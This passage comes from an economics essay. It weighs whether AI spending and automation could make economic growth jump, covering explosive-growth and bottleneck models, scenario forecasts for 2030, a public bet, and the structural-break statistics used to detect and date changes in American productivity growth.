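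Adding up yearly spending, as Moorhouse does, overstates how much AI equipment will exist at any one time compared with railways, because chips lose value faster than track. If a country whose economy stays the same size spends 2 per cent of GDP a year on chips that lose a quarter of their value annually, the stock stops growing when it is worth 8 per cent of GDP. At that point, the chips lose 2 per cent of GDP in value each year, so all the new spending goes on replacements. If the country spends the same amount on track that loses 2.5 per cent of its value a year, the stock keeps growing towards 80 per cent of GDP.

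It also means that an AI crash would leave less behind than the railway boom did. Americans eventually abandoned about 63 per cent of their peak railway mileage, but only decades after the boom, as cars and lorries took over the traffic. If AI companies stopped buying chips for five years, they would still have buildings and power connections, but their processors would be old.

This comparison has two limits. Companies often replace chips because better ones have come out, not because the old ones broke, so replacement usually buys more computing power for the same money. A trained model also doesn't wear out, although it can become outdated. Its owner can copy it to new chips at little cost, which a railway company could not do with its tunnels.

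### Why spending is not the growth effect

National accounts count a data centre as output while workers are building it, so it raises GDP during construction even if nobody ever uses it. A productivity gain comes later, if at all, when people use the data centre to produce more with the same effort, and that gain can last after construction ends.

Construction also adds to growth only while spending is rising. On Slok's figures, investment by the big cloud companies rises from 1.4 per cent of GDP in 2025 to 3.1 per cent in 2027, which adds about 0.85 percentage points a year to growth before subtracting imports. If spending then stays near 3 per cent, as analysts expect, almost all of that boost disappears. A fall in spending would reduce growth. An economist who later tested the series for a structural break might find one in these years that had nothing to do with what AI can do.

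Imports make the boost smaller. If all the equipment for the $8.2 billion campus came from abroad, only the remaining $2.6 billion would count towards American GDP. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports an estimate by three Federal Reserve Board economists that AI spending added about 0.73 percentage points to growth of 2.1 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, after subtracting 0.45 points for net imports of computers and parts. Estimates that ignore imports are much larger. For example, the ING economist James Knightley calculates that technology investment, broadly defined, made up half of GDP growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026.

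Even the net figures leave out the work builders would otherwise have done. American home building shrank at an annual rate of 3.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the first estimate, and *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) attributes this to competition from data centres. The whole economy grew at a rate of 4.3 per cent that quarter, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Faster investment was one of the main reasons growth picked up, so the 4.3 per cent figure is weak evidence that AI has made anyone more productive.

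Past booms give little support to the idea that heavy investment leads to lasting growth. Aldasoro and colleagues studied six, including the dot-com boom and several in mining and oil. Growth fell by more than 1 percentage point on average in the year after a boom ended, and they found little evidence of a sustained rise over the following five years. But they compared growth after each boom with growth during it, when construction was adding to GDP. Comparing it with growth before the boom would be a fairer test of the investment. Most of the six booms also had little to do with new technology.

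British railways show the gap in timing more clearly. Investment peaked in 1847, during a speculative boom known as the Railway Mania. In Crafts's growth accounts, however, railways added most to growth in 1850–70, when the boom was over and the lines were carrying traffic. In the United States, a financial crash interrupted railway building in 1873, but the network had more than doubled by 1890.

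The telecoms boom ended more abruptly. Investment peaked at 1.2 per cent of GDP in 2000 and then collapsed, and most of the new fibre-optic cable lay unused. GDP growth fell, partly because companies had stopped building. Yet American output per hour kept growing quickly until about 2004, as firms learned to use equipment they already had. It is unclear how much of that gain came from the new cables, because computers and software were also improving.

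Wachter and Wachter nevertheless try to infer a productivity gain from the spending. They assume that companies invest only as much as they expect to earn back. For investment to rise from $155 billion in 2022 to an estimated $1.09 trillion in 2027, productivity in the AI sector would have to increase about 2.7-fold. They describe the boom as "in investment data, but not yet in productivity data". Their calculation is useful for estimating what the companies must believe, but it can't show that they are right. The same reasoning applied to telecoms in 2000 would have implied profits that many investors never received.

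## Could AI make growth jump?

Spending on data centres adds to growth only while the spending is rising, so a lasting jump would have to come from the use of AI. Earlier technologies give little reason to expect one. In growth-accounting estimates, steam, electricity and computers never added more than about 2 percentage points to annual growth, and they took decades to add that much. AI might be different because it could replace workers in nearly every task, and companies could then expand the workforce by building more machines.

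Economists and AI researchers disagree about how likely AI is to make growth jump. Their forecasts of how much it will add to yearly growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Much of the gap comes from different assumptions about how quickly people will put AI to use and how much the work it cannot do will hold back the rest of the economy.

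### If machines could do every job

Today, extra machines are of limited use without extra workers to run them. In the production function from the first section, with a capital share of one third, doubling the capital stock raises output by only 26 per cent. If machines could do every job, twice as many machines would produce twice as much. Output would then be proportional to capital, and the economy would grow at a rate of

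growth = saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation

Suppose people save and invest a quarter of output, each dollar of capital produces 40 cents of output a year, and 5 per cent of the capital wears out each year. Growth is then 0.25 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 5 per cent a year. If better machines raise output to 80 cents per dollar of capital, growth rises to 15 per cent. This is a growth effect, since the faster rate lasts as long as the three numbers stay the same.

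Small changes in those numbers can remove the jump. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) assume that American capital is worth 3.5 times yearly output, which makes output per unit of capital 0.29. At that figure, growth would be only 2.1 per cent. AI chips also lose about a quarter of their value each year. If the whole capital stock consisted of chips, even 80 cents of yearly output per dollar of chips would not cover the cost of replacing them at this saving rate. For growth to jump, machines must therefore be cheap relative to what they produce, as well as able to replace workers.

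Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimated how cheap. They define explosive growth as world output at least 30 per cent above its highest level in any earlier year, a pace that would double the economy in less than three years. In one of their models, AI systems can do any job a person can, and investors divide their money between these digital workers and ordinary capital. Technology doesn't improve at all, but growth still exceeds 30 per cent if

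cost of a digital worker ≤ $150,000 × (saving rate)^(10/7)

They put the cost of matching one worker at about $15,000, based on the price of chips and an estimate that the human brain does 10^15 calculations a second. At that price, a saving rate of 20 per cent, which is normal for a Western country, is enough. Matching the American labour force of 165 million would cost about $2.5 trillion, less than four years of investment by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at their 2026 pace.

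The $15,000 figure is the weakest part of the argument. It assumes that software uses computing power as efficiently as the brain does, and it leaves out the robot bodies that digital workers would need for physical jobs. If these tripled the cost to $45,000, people would have to save 43 per cent of output.

Automated research would speed growth up further. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate that 1 per cent more research eventually raises American productivity by about 0.32 per cent, a modest return because ideas keep getting harder to find. If machines did both the research and the production, and the economy doubled its spending on each, the extra capital would double output and the extra research would raise it by another quarter, to 2.5 times its original level. The extra output would pay for still more machines and research, and each doubling would take less time than the last, as on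 Kremer's curve for world history. Growth would accelerate like this even if doubling the capital raised output by only 61 per cent.

### Why earlier technologies did not have this effect

Electricity and computers also made the economy more productive and helped researchers, yet American growth stayed near 2 per cent, which is a reason to doubt that AI would make it jump. Erdil and Besiroglu explain the steady growth by population. In Kremer's account, more output led to more people, who produced more ideas. That feedback broke when people in richer countries began having fewer children. A better motor could make each worker more productive, but a factory owner could not use the profits to manufacture more workers. If AI can fully replace people, investors could use profits to build more AI workers, and the old feedback would return.

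In the debate with Matt Clancy, Besiroglu added that the acceleration would have precedents (Clancy and Besiroglu). Growth rose greatly after people adopted farming and again with industry, and many poorer countries have grown at double-digit rates while catching up with richer ones. These precedents support the point only in part, because countries that are catching up can copy existing machines and methods, and the richest economies have nobody to copy. The accelerations that came with farming and industry also took far longer than a decade or two.

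Besiroglu was answering Clancy's warning that a model becomes less trustworthy the further people take it from the conditions it was built to explain. The warning seems right, and Erdil and Besiroglu make a similar point. They think widespread automation followed by explosive growth is about as likely as not by 2100, but warn against confidence in that estimate. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* describes their paper as a useful thought experiment with a limited method.

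On this account, growth would jump soon after the invention of AI that can replace workers in general at a low enough cost. Investors would still have to build the machines, but that might take years rather than the decades that factory owners needed to make good use of motors.

### The work that machines cannot do

The main counterargument is that growth could be limited by bottlenecks, which are essential tasks that stay hard to improve while others get cheaper. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, starts from the economist William Baumol's observation that farming and manufacturing became so productive that their share of the economy shrank, while spending shifted towards services that had improved more slowly. Growth therefore depends increasingly on "what is essential and yet hard to improve" rather than on what people have become good at.

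Suppose, for example, that output depends on ten equally important tasks and equals their harmonic mean:

output = 10 / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/x₁₀)

Each x is the amount of one task that gets done. If every x is 1, output is 1. If AI can do unlimited amounts of five of the ten tasks, the terms for those tasks fall to zero and output only doubles, to 10/5, or 2. With unlimited amounts of eight tasks, output is 10/2, or 5. The earlier formula for the speed-up of AI research, 1/(1 − m), gives the same results.

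In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) recommend thinking about the level of output first and converting it to a growth rate afterwards. Doubling output over 15 years takes growth of 4.7 per cent a year, and a fivefold rise takes about 11 per cent. Growth of 17 per cent a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

However, the example assumes that workers whose tasks become free do no other work. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and were equally good at them, the gains would be much larger.

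| Tasks that AI makes free | Output if workers do not move | Yearly growth over 15 years | Output if they all move | Yearly growth over 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4.7% | 4 times | 9.7% |
| 80% | 5 times | 11% | 25 times | 24% |
| 90% | 10 times | 17% | 100 times | 36% |

The truth probably lies between these cases, because an unemployed accountant can become a nurse or an electrician, but not immediately. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* simulates an economy in which no worker moves to other work and growth faces two other obstacles. World output in the simulations still grew by 12 per cent a year when machines did 40 per cent of tasks, and growth became explosive at around full automation. These rates are higher than readers might expect from the table because they depend on how quickly automation and investment are rising, as well as on how many tasks machines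 already do.

An even bigger uncertainty is how well more of one task can make up for less of another. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution. If it is e, a number below 1, and AI makes a share f of tasks free while workers stay where they are, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − f))^(e / (1 − e))

The harmonic mean corresponds to an e of 0.5. If AI makes half of all tasks free, output rises by 19 per cent when e is 0.2, doubles when e is 0.5 and grows 16-fold when e is 0.8. Conversable Economist reports an illustrative calculation by Charles Jones that also gives 19 per cent, for AI that replaces all cognitive labour, which is half of the economy's inputs. That would take a few decades, so it would add well under 1 percentage point to yearly growth.

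Nobody knows the value of e for an economy full of capable AI. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 but note that published estimates fall on both sides of 1. If e is above 1, no task is essential, so these bottlenecks don't arise. The value may also rise over time as people find ways around the tasks that machines cannot do.

### Steady growth or a late explosion

Bottlenecks can keep growth steady even when machines end up doing nearly every task. In Aghion and colleagues' model, if e is 0.5 and machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, output per worker settles into growth of 2 per cent a year without any other technical progress. In their own example, workers still earn about two-thirds of national income when they do almost none of the tasks, because the few tasks left to them are scarce and essential. Output grows smoothly throughout, with no year in which growth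 jumps.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, fitted a model of this kind to American data. They found that automation raised productivity mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but machines had kept improving, 87 per cent of the growth in total factor productivity in private business up to 2023 would not have happened. They had no direct record of which tasks machines had taken over, so they asked ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic". The exact percentage is doubtful as a result, but the finding suggests that past growth came from machines taking over tasks a few at a time over a long period.

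They then simulated two futures. If AI continues the pattern of American business as a whole, growth rises to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If the whole economy starts to automate as quickly as the computer industry has, output in the model becomes infinite around 2060. This shows that growth keeps accelerating in the model, not that output would literally be infinite. Even in this scenario, output becomes infinite only once machines take over the last tasks that people still do.

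On this view, the jump in growth would date from the removal of the last bottleneck. That bottleneck might be an unglamorous task, such as repairing pipes, which machines might learn long after they had outdone people at mathematics. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks bottlenecks explain most of the disagreement between economists, who take them very seriously, and AI researchers.

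In an earlier model by Korinek and Suh, growth also jumps only when automation is nearly complete, but this happens sooner. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (Cunningham, 2025) summarises the model's main scenario, in which machines can do everything within 20 years and growth rises to about 18 per cent a year. Once automation passes a certain point, labour is no longer scarce and wages collapse.

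### Two forecasts from one formula

Other economists ask only what AI will add over the next decade. They often use a simple approximation:

productivity gain = share of work AI can affect × part of it worth doing with AI × average saving on that part

According to MIT Sloan, the economist Daron Acemoglu bases his estimate on the finding that AI could replace or assist with nearly 20 per cent of American work tasks. Using AI would be profitable for only about a quarter of these, or 5 per cent of all tasks, because it often costs more to implement than it saves. He estimates that AI would raise productivity by about 0.7 per cent over ten years, which implies an average saving of roughly 14 per cent on those tasks. With the extra investment this would encourage, GDP would be 1.1 to 1.8 per cent higher.

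The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs. According to Jones and Tonetti, Aghion and Bunel estimate a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, against less than 0.1 for Acemoglu. The estimates are easy to confuse because Acemoglu's total for a whole decade is 0.7 per cent.

Moderate disagreements about several inputs can multiply into a tenfold difference. If AI could affect 40 per cent of tasks instead of 20, half of these were profitable instead of a quarter, and the average saving were 35 per cent instead of 14, the total would be 7 per cent over the decade instead of 0.7. These figures are illustrative and are not Aghion and Bunel's own inputs.

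Acemoglu based his lower figures on studies of AI in real workplaces, which was sensible at the time, but those studies covered much weaker systems. In 2026 AI agents can finish some programming projects that would once have occupied a team for a year, so a saving of 14 per cent now looks too low for at least some work. It is less clear that the share of tasks AI can do profitably has risen as much, because checking the results and reorganising the work still cost money.

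In both forecasts, the gain from AI arrives as firms find profitable uses for it, so the growth would date to AI's wide use rather than its invention or release. The formula leaves out new products and faster research. If these turn out to matter most, both forecasts are too low.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues extend the same approach in a paper for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. They describe three possible paths for the American economy up to the start of 2030 and do not say how likely each is. They estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14 per cent of the economy's work, and that people were using it for about 10 per cent of that work. The table gives their assumptions and results for 2030.

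| Scenario | Work AI can affect | Part of it done with AI | Productivity gain where people use it | GDP compared with no AI | Growth in the year to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 20% | 20% | 35% | +1.6% | 2.4% |
| Substantial | 30% | 40% | 57% | +8.3% | 5.4% |
| Extreme | 50% | 60% | 123% | +32.4% | 15.4% |

Without AI, growth in the model would be 2 per cent. In the substantial scenario, AI does 12 per cent of all work. Multiplying this share by the gain from AI, 0.45 in logarithms, and by labour's 60 per cent share of income gives an increase in total factor productivity of about 3 per cent. GDP rises by more than productivity because investors add capital. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock is 56 per cent larger than it would have been without AI.

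The effect of AI on growth depends greatly on how fast it is adopted. If AI use follows a logistic curve, as Korinek and colleagues assume, their figures imply that it would spread from 10 to 90 per cent of the work it can affect in about 19 years in the modest scenario, 9 in the substantial one and 6 in the extreme one. Greene and colleagues' figures were 27.5 years for the median technology and 7.2 for a typical one from 2011. For the extreme scenario to happen, AI would therefore have to spread a little faster than recent technologies, which are often simple consumer products, while the range of work it can do more than triples in three and a half years. That is possible, but the substantial scenario fits the record better.

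Even the extreme scenario might produce only a temporary jump. By 2030, AI does nearly half of today's cognitive work, but it can't do physical work in the model. If the same curves continued, the yearly addition to productivity would peak around 2031 and then shrink, because less cognitive work would be left to take over. The rise and fall would have the same shape as for the single invention in the first section, but much taller and narrower. Robots could prolong the jump by letting AI do physical work, which is largely why Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030.

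Faster research adds very little. In the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is 0.6 per cent larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI, partly because the benefits of research take decades to build up and partly because laboratories still depend on physical work. Korinek and colleagues regard this as a lower bound, since their model leaves out some of the ways in which better AI could help to create better AI. This omission matters most for anyone who expects an explosion, because the model cannot produce one and its results are therefore not evidence against one.

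Korinek told NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that an AI that can do amazing things has no economic impact if nobody uses it, which implies that a jump in growth would date from AI's adoption rather than its invention. The three paths hardly differ until after 2027. Korinek expects the next year or two to show how quickly abilities, adoption and productivity are rising, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), though other economic shocks could hide the early signs.

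### Decades of adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor, who also doubt that AGI would have a recognisable starting date, expect adoption to be much slower. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes three stages, each with its own speed limit: progress in AI itself, turning it into useful products, and the changes that people and organisations must make to use those products. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, and think the economic effects will take decades, as they did with electricity.

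Early figures on AI use give them some support. A Census Bureau survey that Korinek and colleagues cite found that 18 per cent of American firms, employing 32 per cent of workers, used AI in late 2025. But most of these firms used it for only a few tasks and some of the time, which is why Korinek and colleagues set its use in mid-2026 at 10 per cent of the work it could affect. People can start using AI in an afternoon, but reorganising a hospital or an insurance company around it takes much longer.

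Slow adoption could prevent a jump even if AI's eventual effect is very large. Suppose AI doubles output in the end, as it would if half of all tasks became free and workers did not move. If it takes 30 years to spread from 10 to 90 per cent of its users, it adds at most 2.5 percentage points to yearly growth. If it takes 7.2 years, it adds 10.6 points at its peak, and only then would growth reach double digits. Narayanan and Kapoor think that wide use would be the event that mattered, and that it would take a generation.

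Their comparison with electricity is weakest for work done entirely on computers. Factory owners waited for old buildings to wear out before they could make full use of electric motors, but a software company can replace an old model with a new one overnight. The comparison is stronger for the rest of the economy. In the 2025 data that Korinek and colleagues use, about 38 per cent of American workers are outside management, professional, sales and office jobs.

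### Five conditions and a bet

Moll and Imas accept that AI's abilities are growing explosively, and they see nothing in standard growth theory that limits growth to single digits. They nevertheless consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4–5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline. In their view, double-digit growth requires five things to happen together:

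- machines quickly take over work throughout the economy
- people keep spending heavily on what machines produce, instead of shifting their money to human services or to scarce goods such as land
- the output finds buyers, and firms invest enough to produce it
- cyberattacks that use AI do not destroy much of the gain
- AI automates research and makes technology itself improve explosively

If each of the five conditions had a 70 per cent chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be 17 per cent. But they are probably not independent, because AI that could automate research would also be better at automating everything else. That makes it more likely that several would hold at once.

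The five conditions may also be stricter than necessary. In the model where output is proportional to capital, growth reaches 15 per cent with no automated research. It also exceeds 15 per cent in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, where research contributes almost nothing. The first three conditions are harder to do without, because they concern bottlenecks and missing demand, which can hold back growth however good the technology is. If all five had to hold, the jump would date from whichever came last, which might be a change in regulation or a wave of investment instead of an advance in AI.

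Moll has bet money against a jump in growth. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms, which the participants agreed in August 2026 on the social network X. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if inflation-adjusted American output per person rises by at least 15 per cent within a year by the end of 2033. Moll and Andrew Ho, who win otherwise, have staked $240,000 against the others' $60,000.

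To decide whether growth has jumped, the participants in the bet will compare each quarter's output per person with the highest level it had reached up to a year earlier, so a rebound from a deep recession doesn't count. Only humans count as people, even if official statistics one day include AI systems in the population. The bet ends as soon as official figures show a qualifying quarter, which would happen by about the start of 2030 in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario.

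The stakes imply a 20 per cent chance of such growth, but this is only a rough guide to what the participants believe. If Albanie and Cohen won, the country would be rapidly getting richer, so an extra dollar would probably matter less. For the money alone, the bet would therefore be worth taking only if they thought the jump somewhat more likely than 20 per cent. Moll would pay MacAskill's share to a charity of MacAskill's choice that works on problems such as AI safety.

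## Would the statistics show a jump, and do they?

Moll and the others should be able to settle their bet easily, because a 15 per cent rise in output per person within a year would be obvious in the official figures. Smaller changes are much harder to see. American productivity growth roughly halved around 1973 and roughly doubled in the mid-1990s, and both times economists took years to agree that anything had changed. Productivity growth has risen again since about 2022, but the increase is too small and too recent to date reliably, and it began before many firms were using generative AI.

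### Searching for a break

Suppose an economist suspects in advance that growth changed in the first quarter of 1973. The economist can compare average growth before and after that quarter and ask whether chance alone could explain the gap. In the simplest case, the test statistic is

F = (average after − average before)² / (variance of that difference)

In a long series with no real change, F exceeds about 3.8 only one time in twenty. Gregory Chow proposed this kind of test in 1960.

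Usually nobody knows the date in advance. An economist who picks the most suspicious quarter on a chart and then applies Chow's test will find too many breaks, because almost any random series has some quarter where the averages before and after differ noticeably. Richard Quandt, also in 1960, proposed calculating F for every possible date and keeping the largest. The date with the largest F is the best estimate of when the break happened, but that F must pass a higher threshold to allow for the search. According to the software maker EViews, Donald Andrews worked out the theory behind these thresholds in 1993, and Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron later extended the method to several breaks. In an example from the textbook chapter *Nonstationarity II* that tests three coefficients at once, the threshold is 4.71, whereas it would be about 2.6 for a date known in advance.

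The search has to leave out both ends of the series, because an average over a few quarters is unreliable. Economists often exclude the first and last 15 per cent. Official American productivity figures start in 1947, so 15 per cent is now about twelve years, and a test on the whole series can't place a break later than 2014. It couldn't place one at the end of 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, until about 2036. Economists can test recent dates sooner by starting the series later, which leaves them less data, or by excluding less of it, which means they need a larger F to find a break.

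Finding a break and dating it require different methods, which *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen 2001) reviews. A break can be statistically clear even when its date is very uncertain. *International Evidence on Time-Variation in Trend Labor Productivity Growth* (Wegmüller 2016) tested 15 economies and found breaks in ten. Japan's productivity growth fell from 8.2 to 2.5 per cent a year, and the 90 per cent confidence interval for the date runs only from 1971 to 1974. Norway's first break took growth from 4.9 to 3.1 per cent. The best estimate of its date is 1980, but the interval runs from 1965 to 2001.

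These tests also assume that growth changes suddenly. If it changes slowly, economists may find no break, or may find one and attach an exact date to a gradual change. This is a serious weakness when the supposed cause is an invention, because new technologies usually spread gradually.

### The turning points of 1973 and the 1990s

Fernald (2007), in *Trend Breaks, Long-Run Restrictions, and Contractionary Technology Improvements*, applied Bai and Perron's method to output per hour in American private business from 1950 to 2004. The best-fitting dates were a slowdown after the first quarter of 1973 and a speed-up after the first quarter of 1997, two years later than the usual date. A single break was not statistically significant, because growth was similar at the start and end of the period. The slow years in between stood out only when Fernald allowed for two breaks.

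Wegmüller found no significant break in American productivity growth between 1960 and 2013. That period leaves out the fast growth of the 1950s and adds a decade in which growth slowed again. Wegmüller warns that evidence of American breaks is fragile and depends on the years covered and on when the researcher downloaded the data. If the evidence for the best-known turning points in modern productivity is this fragile, a smaller one is unlikely to be dated firmly.

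People living through these changes had even less evidence. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) collects the estimates of trend growth that official forecasters published at the time. The president's Council of Economic Advisers put it at 2.8 per cent in 1971, 2.4 per cent in 1974, 2.1 per cent in 1977 and 1.5 per cent in 1979, so it took about six years to recognise the full slowdown. The Congressional Budget Office's estimate was 1.3 per cent in 1995 and only 1.2 per cent in 1997. It rose to 1.8 per cent in 1999 and 2.7 per cent in 2001, then fell to 2.2 per cent after that year's recession.

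The forecasters were slow for a good reason. Edge and colleagues closely reproduced their estimates with a simple rule:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest year's growth − old estimate)

If growth rises permanently from 1.5 to 3 per cent, this rule raises the estimate by only 0.17 percentage points in the first year and closes less than half the gap in five years. A forecaster who reacted faster would have noticed the 1990s boom sooner, but would also have mistaken many ordinary good years for a permanent rise in growth.

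More data can help economists recognise a change in trend sooner. *Tracking the New Economy* (Kahn and Rich, 2003) found that productivity figures alone could not establish such a change. It added hourly pay and consumer spending, which should grow in line with productivity over the long run. *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (Kahn and Rich, 2006) estimated the probability that the economy was in a fast state, with trend growth of 2.9 per cent a year, or a slow one, with 1.3 per cent. With only the figures available at the time, its model would have detected the speed-up of the 1990s within two years. Most economists accepted it only during the recession of 2001, when productivity kept growing fairly fast.

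Kahn and Rich already knew about the boom when they built the model, so its next test was more informative. In late 2005 the model began to show a rising risk of slow growth. Statisticians then revised the pay figures upwards, the estimated risk fell below 5 per cent, and Kahn and Rich called the episode a "false alarm". Economists now usually date the end of the boom to 2004, so the alarm was probably right.

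### Revised figures

Statisticians revise productivity figures for years after publishing them. The FRED Blog's *Productivity growth, as seen in 1996* (2026) compares estimates, published at different times, of average productivity growth in 1989–95. In September 1996 the official figure was 0.89 per cent a year. By February 2000 it was 1.40 per cent, partly because statisticians had started to count software as investment, and in June 2026 it was 1.51 per cent.

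Anderson and Kliesen (2005) describe the resulting argument inside the Federal Reserve in the 1990s. Reports from individual firms suggested that productivity was growing faster, but the national figures at first showed little gain. Chairman Alan Greenspan believed the firms and argued against raising interest rates too early. Later revisions supported his view that the old figures were too low. But they also raised the estimates of growth before 1995, which on its own makes the later speed-up look smaller.

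Glaser, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *How large are long-term revisions to estimates of U.S. labor productivity growth?*, measured the usual size of these revisions for 2000–2015. The estimate of a quarter's annualized growth changed by an average of 1.6 percentage points, up or down, in the five years after it was first published. These revisions partly cancel over several years, but the estimate of average growth for the whole period still fell from 2.2 to 1.9 per cent.

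Even perfect early figures would leave most of the uncertainty. Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025) found that economists' estimates of the trend change mainly because data for new quarters arrive, and less because statisticians revise old data. In 1997 nobody could know whether the faster productivity growth would last without figures for later years such as 1999.

### How large a jump has to be

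A small calculation shows why size matters so much. Suppose an economist knows the old average growth rate and the date when growth may have risen. The average of n independent quarters has a standard error equal to the standard deviation of quarterly growth divided by the square root of n. For a rise to equal two standard errors, a common threshold for statistical significance, the economist needs

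number of quarters = (2 × standard deviation / rise in growth)²

Glaser and colleagues' figures for 2000–2015 give a standard deviation of 2.9 percentage points, at annual rates, after five years of revisions. Kahn and Rich put it at nearly 4 points for the whole period since 1947. The table rounds these to 3 and 4 points.

| Lasting rise in yearly growth | Quarters needed, standard deviation of 3 | Quarters needed, standard deviation of 4 |
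|---|---|---|
| 0.7 points | 74 (over 18 years) | 131 (33 years) |
| 1 point | 36 (9 years) | 64 (16 years) |
| 3 points | 4 | 8 |
| 5 points | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 |

These waits are underestimates. Because of random variation, a true rise of 1 point has only an even chance of passing the threshold after 36 quarters. For an 80 per cent chance, the economist would have to wait about 18 years, and longer still if the date of the rise were unknown. A rise of 10 points would probably stand out in its first quarter, although a single quarter could not show that it would last.

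Korinek and colleagues' growth scenarios for 2030 therefore differ greatly in how easily the change could be detected. In the extreme scenario, GDP growth is 13 percentage points higher than it would be without AI, and economists could date the change to within a year or so. In the modest one, it is 0.4 points higher. If GDP growth varies about as much as productivity growth, that rise would take 56 years to detect, by which time many other things would have changed.

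### Why a date does not name a cause

Even a well-dated break in productivity growth would not show that AI caused it. Like productivity growth, hours worked per person in the United States were high before the 1970s, low for the next two decades and high again in the late 1990s. Fernald sees no obvious reason to infer a causal link from what may be "the chance correlation of three data points", since trends in schooling, government jobs and ageing probably explain the pattern in hours.

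The slowdown of 1973 has several possible causes too, including higher oil prices and the end of most interstate highway building. Wegmüller dates breaks in Canada, Finland, France, Italy and Japan to 1973 and 1974. These countries were at different stages of development, so they probably did not all exhaust one technology at once. A shared shock such as the rise in oil prices fits the timing better, but the end of the fast recovery from the Second World War could also have contributed.

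At least as many other things were changing in the years around ChatGPT's release. Americans changed jobs and started businesses at unusually high rates after the worst of the pandemic, and many office workers kept working from home. Energy prices jumped in 2022 and then fell. Productivity also moves with the business cycle, because firms use their staff and machines more intensively when orders are strong. A national productivity average mixes all of these effects with whatever AI contributed.

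### American productivity in late 2026

The newest official figures, published on 8 December in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), show output per hour growing at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest in six years. The estimate a few weeks earlier was 3.6 per cent. Output also grew at 4.9 per cent, and hours did not change. Over the full year, output per hour grew more slowly, by 2.4 per cent, revised up from the preliminary figure in the Bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

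Productivity growth has averaged 2.2 per cent since 1947, with a standard deviation of 3 points, so a quarter at 4.9 per cent is good but not unusual. Part of the rise in output came from building data centres, not from using them. Since the end of 2019, productivity has grown by 2.3 per cent a year, compared with 1.5 per cent in 2007–19. American productivity growth has therefore returned to its post-war average after a weak decade, a much smaller change than the jumps that some forecasters expect from AI.

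Over the past year, productivity rose by 5.0 per cent in non-financial corporations but fell by 0.1 per cent in manufacturing. People who expect large gains from AI could reasonably cite the corporate figure, but the corporate data for the latest quarter are preliminary, and it is unclear why they differ so much from the 2.4 per cent for business as a whole.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve Board economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effect on national productivity growth appears small so far, and that the recent pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. They finished most of their analysis in June 2026, before the strong third quarter. They still think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity.

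Chad Syverson, one of the economists behind the productivity J-curve, is less certain about the present. His August 2026 paper for the Economic Innovation Group compares growth of about 1.5 per cent a year in the 2010s with about 2.2 per cent since mid-2022. If that difference lasted a decade, GDP per person would be 7 per cent higher. The acceleration began when investment in AI was still small, which counts against AI as the only initial cause. But AI could have started to contribute later, and Syverson thinks this becomes more plausible the longer the fast growth continues.

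Under the detection formula, four years of data give a standard error of 0.75 points, slightly more than the 0.7-point rise. Growth could easily have risen this much by chance, with no change in the underlying trend since the 2010s. The J-curve adds to the doubt because, by Syverson's account, official figures can understate the gains from a new technology for more than a decade.

In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2026) points to the business cycle. Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 1.8 per cent in the fourth quarter of 2025. Frey reports that growth was only 0.2 per cent after the San Francisco Fed removed the effect of working people and machines harder. The gap is suggestive, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The first covers one quarter and the second a whole year, and the second also appears to measure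 total factor productivity, which leaves out gains from extra equipment.

### Industries and firms that use AI more

Comparisons between industries can remove some of the influences that affect the whole country at once. If AI is already raising productivity, growth should have picked up most where firms use AI most. Syverson tested this by measuring how much each sector added to national productivity growth:

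sector's contribution = its productivity growth × its share of all hours worked

Syverson calculated how much each sector's average contribution changed between 2007–19 and 2019–25, and compared that change with the employment-weighted share of the sector's firms using AI in a 2025 Census Bureau survey. AI use was highest in information, finance and professional services, and lowest in mining, construction, and hotels and restaurants.

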